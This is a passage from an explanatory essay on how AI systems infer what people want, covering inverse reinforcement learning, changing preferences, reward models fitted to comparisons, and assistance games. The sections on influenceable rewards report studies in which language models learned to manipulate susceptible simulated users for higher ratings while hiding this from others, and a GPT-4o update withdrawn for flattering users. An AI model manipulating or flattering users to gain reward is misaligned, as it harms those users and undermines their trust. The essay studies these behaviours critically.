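where c is a positive constant that measures how strongly the assumption holds. A better model of the person then guarantees a smaller bound on the error. The assumption can fail even in simple navigation problems, and an observer might not notice.

They tested this in simulations and with ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The program had to infer where they were trying to land. Its error shrank as its model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards how they really played, and there was no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the answer. But the program had to infer only one number, and what a person wants can rarely be described by one number.

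The two teams' results are compatible. Hong and colleagues compared reward functions by their numerical distance, so rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 count as almost the same even though they make opposite actions optimal. They also assumed that only one reward function fits best, which sets aside the problem behind the discounting example. Their bound applies when an analyst already has good reasons to consider only a few kinds of reward.

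More data can't correct a wrong model of the person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates errors in estimating a person's behaviour from errors in the model used to explain it. When the model is wrong, the method still produces a well-defined reward function, but that function may not be the person's own.

### People still learning what they like

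So far, we have assumed that Ruth knows what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning what she wants. The learner finds out how much she enjoys each choice, but the observer sees only what she chooses.

Suppose a new canteen opens at the warehouse. Ruth would get 1 unit of enjoyment from the dal, 0.6 from the soup and 0.2 from the pie, but doesn't know this yet. Her regret is the total enjoyment she has missed by not having the best dish every day. If she has pie on Monday, soup on Tuesday and dal for the rest of the week, her regret is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. A "no-regret" learner is someone whose average regret per day shrinks towards zero, so she may make mistakes forever, but they become rare or trivial.

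An observer who knows only this can still learn what is best for Ruth by predicting each day that her favourite is whatever she had the day before. If the observer's first guess is soup, the five guesses are soup, pie, soup, dal and dal, which fall short of the best dish by a total of 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.6. This total is Ruth's regret over the first four days plus the shortfall from the observer's first guess. That shortfall is at most 1 if rewards run from 0 to 1, so the observer's average error shrinks along with Ruth's average regret. The same method works when her favourite depends on the situation. The observer remembers her last choice in each situation, and the total error then includes one blind guess per situation.

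The observer can't learn how strongly Ruth prefers her favourite. To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues imagine a learner who makes the same choice every day from the start. If Ruth always has the dal, she may get 1 from it and 0 from each of the other two dishes, or she may get a third from each of the three. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, and her regret is zero. Treated as points in space, the two sets of rewards are about 0.82 apart, so any estimate must be at least about 0.41 from one of them. So whatever the observer estimates each day, the average error never falls below that level for at least one of the two sets.

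The second kind of learner follows the logit choice rule. Each day she chooses a dish with probability proportional to e<sup>β × her current estimate of its reward</sup>, where β measures how reliably she picks the dish she thinks is better. Her estimates approach the truth fast enough that their average error shrinks towards zero.

The observer can now use how often she chooses each dish. If β is 1 and Ruth has had dal 600 times, soup 300 times and pie 100 times, the dal's reward exceeds the soup's by about log(600/300) ≈ 0.69, and the soup's exceeds the pie's by about log(300/100) ≈ 1.10. The proof that this works splits the error in these frequencies into two parts:

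1. Ruth's actual choices differ by chance from her average probabilities so far. This gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of days, like the error in estimating a coin's bias from repeated tosses.
2. Her average probabilities include early days when she was mistaken about the food. A small error in her estimates changes her probabilities only slightly, so this gap shrinks as her average error does.

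The observer then takes logarithms to convert the frequencies into rewards. This magnifies the errors for dishes she rarely chooses, so the observer learns most slowly about the dishes she likes least.

The strengths can be recovered only because Ruth keeps ordering pie after she knows she likes it least. A no-regret learner would eventually stop ordering it, or almost stop. The recovery therefore depends mostly on the logit assumption, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge is not a model of how people explore. They also leave open whether an observer can match a logit learner's overall choice probabilities at the rate they conjecture. Neither assumption covers the shopper who never tries celeriac because she wrongly expects to dislike it, since she never finds out that she is wrong.

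### Inferring beliefs from exploration

Someone who is still exploring their options reveals more than someone who has settled on one. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) consider a friend trying out slot machines in a casino. An observer sees which machines the friend plays, but not the winnings, and tries to infer how good the friend thinks each machine is.

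They build on a strategy called Thompson sampling. The player keeps a range of plausible values for each machine, draws one value at random from each range, and plays the machine with the highest draw. A machine that seems worse still gets played if the player is unsure about it. Petriconi and colleagues approximate the chance of playing a machine by

v((believed average payout − threshold) / uncertainty),

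where v is a known rising curve and the threshold makes the chances add up to 1. Under their assumptions, the observer can calculate the uncertainty by counting how often the friend has played each machine.

Suppose v is the standard bell-curve formula, and the friend plays machine A 84% of the time and machine B 16%. These percentages imply that the friend believes A's average payout is above the threshold by one unit of A's uncertainty, and B's is below it by one unit of B's uncertainty. If the uncertainties are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, the friend must believe that A pays 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 more than B on average.

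The method stops working once the friend has almost settled on A. Mistaking a 16% chance of playing B for 17% moves the observer's estimate for B by 0.04 units of uncertainty, but mistaking 0.1% for 1.1% moves it by 0.8 units. The method therefore uses only rounds in which the friend still plays both machines fairly often. It worked in simulations, including with learners that didn't quite follow the assumed formula, but Petriconi and colleagues did not test it on people.

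The friend may also be wrong about the machines. Wenshuo Guo and colleagues showed in 2022 that learning the machines' true payouts from such behaviour is slow, because a good learner soon stops playing the bad ones. For Ruth at the canteen, the method would show what she currently thinks of the pie, which is enough to predict her lunch tomorrow but not whether she would enjoy the pie if she tried it again.

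### People whose wants a program can change

A program that recommends things to Ruth also affects what she comes to like. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent this with a model that has five parts:

- the possible states of the world;
- the possible states of the person's mind, including beliefs, moods and preferences;
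- the program's possible actions;
- a rule for how each action changes both the world and the person's mind;
- a reward function for each state of mind.

In one of their examples, a program can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them, and gives −100 to the first one he sees. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 to each further one. If the program does nothing, he returns to his original state of mind.

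Suppose doing nothing scores 0, and the program adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. Over ten steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the program will do so, although Bob would have objected at the start. The result depends on whose judgement counts:

| Whose judgement counts | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it plans more than two steps ahead |
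| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it has only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
| Bob's at the next moment only | Leaves him alone |
| Every possible Bob's | Does nothing, because the two Bobs disagree |

A recommender system that gets one point per click can score more by changing its user, because clicks depend on the user's state of mind, which the system can alter. Its designers may still think they have given it a fixed goal, because the scoring rule is the same every day. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases, influence always becomes worthwhile if the program plans far enough ahead. Any points lost in changing someone's mind are lost only once, so if the changed person then gives higher ratings on average, the gains eventually exceed the loss.

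Planning only a short way ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less, so a program that looks only at the short term will recommend it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Fixing the reward at the person's original wants can fail too. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A program that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and stay one, however unhappy he was.

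"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight goals for a program that helps a person whose preferences can change. It finds that each goal either encourages influence the person might reject or makes the program too cautious to be much use. The strictest goal lets the program act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no program. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule for ranking options when choices conflict and, like that rule, often gives no answer.

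The numbers in Bob's example don't establish that converting him is wrong. If the program promoted exercise instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hated it at first and then enjoyed it, many people would want the program to persist. The example does show that "maximise Bob's reward" is an incomplete instruction when he has more than one reward function.

Later experiments found the same incentive in language models. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, and some models learned to manipulate users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. Because the users were simulated, the experiments don't show how often this happens with real people. But in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the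 model flatter users, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

### Scores fitted to comparisons

Developers of language models often collect comparisons instead of ratings. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score and applies the logit choice rule with scores in place of utilities. They choose the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

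A single score per answer can't represent judgements that run in a circle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, just as it would for people who can't tell the answers apart.

Combining different people's judgements can lead to wrong predictions even if everyone has a stable ranking. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the developers collect equally many comparisons of each pair, the fitted model gives B the highest score and predicts that people will prefer B to A about 58% of the time, when only 40% do. B gets the top score because it wins the most comparisons overall, since everybody prefers it to C. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that when models fitted to pooled comparisons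 leave out something that affects people's judgements, they rank answers by their average success against the alternatives. The same could happen with one person whose ranking depends on her mood.

Developers can avoid the first problem by predicting the result of each comparison directly, without scores, as Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023. Such a model can represent a circle of preferences, but a circle has no single best answer, so their method looks for a mixture of answers that no alternative beats more than half the time.

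Comparisons also record what people think after reading both answers. Carroll and colleagues liken this to letting Bob judge at the end, because an answer can win by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding its faults.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies usually infer what people want from clicks, replies and time spent. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in 2023 by asking users about the posts its algorithm chose for them and the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm showed more angry posts and more posts hostile to political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose, and said the hostile ones made them feel worse about the other side.

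When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, users saw less anger and hostility, but possibly also fewer opposing views. So stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to what is good for people, and users may have given answers that made them look reasonable. But treating clicks as what people want is like assuming they want only money, because both replace what people care about with something easy to count.

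Ruth's doughnut shows that the two measures can differ even when her tastes do not change. At home, she would sincerely say that she wanted a salad. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in 2022 that self-control problems account for about 31% of people's social media use. If so, a company that learns only from use will overestimate how much people value its service.

### Predicting choices without a utility function

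Someone who only needs to predict choices can avoid these problems by not inferring what people want. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues did this in 2025 with Centaur, a language model that they trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Given a description of an experiment and what a participant has done so far, Centaur predicts the participant's next choice. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment, and still predicted well when the researchers changed the story or structure of a task.

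Centaur can learn that people name higher prices after seeing a high number, without anyone deciding whether this is a preference or a mistake. For the same reason, its predictions don't show which of those prices a person should pay. A similar model of Ruth could predict that she will go into the doughnut shop if her route passes it, but the designers of a navigation app would still need to know whether she would be glad to be sent another way.

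### Doubting which utility function, or whether there is one

Some designers respond to these problems by making the program uncertain about what the person wants. In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the program tries to maximise the person's reward without being given it in advance. Suppose a program assigns equal probability to a shift being worth 4 or −6 to Ruth, and refusing is worth 0. Accepting without asking is worth −1 on average. If the program asks, and Ruth answers correctly, it accepts only when the shift is worth 4. If asking also lowers her reward by 0.5, it is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 on average, so the program asks. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to consult her and to let her correct it.

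Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that such a program considers different utility functions Ruth might have, but always assumes that she has one. He calls this assumption "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he holds that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so no single ranking can contain them all. If he is right, every utility function the program considers is wrong, and more evidence would only lead it to assign a higher probability to one of them.

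Spizzirri argues that a program only postpones the problem if it keeps several objectives and leaves some options unranked. The program must eventually act, and then it has to weigh the objectives against each other, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person every time.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that people construct many preferences from those values as they go. They propose that designers aim for standards that suit a system's role and that the people it affects could agree on. Ruth's shift program might then follow rules about rest and fairness between colleagues, as a good human assistant would, instead of maximising an estimate of her utility.

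Defenders of assistance games can accept some of this. The reward function can cover promises, other people and the way a decision is made, and the model of Ruth can include temptation and false beliefs. Russell treats changing preferences as an unsolved problem. A false assumption is also not always harmful. If Ruth has no ranking between two good options, a program that picks either does not go against anything she wants, so Spizzirri's claim that an arbitrary choice gives up on serving her values is too strong.

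The defence is weaker when an arbitrary choice would settle something important. If Ruth can't say how much money would justify working on her sabbath, a program limited to ordinary utility functions may treat her silence as missing information and estimate a price from her other choices. It would then accept the shift once the pay was high enough. A program that allowed for unranked options could leave the price unset and let her decide. It would have to ask her more often, and Spizzirri doubts this is practical on a large scale, but for one worker's Saturdays it might take only a few questions a year.
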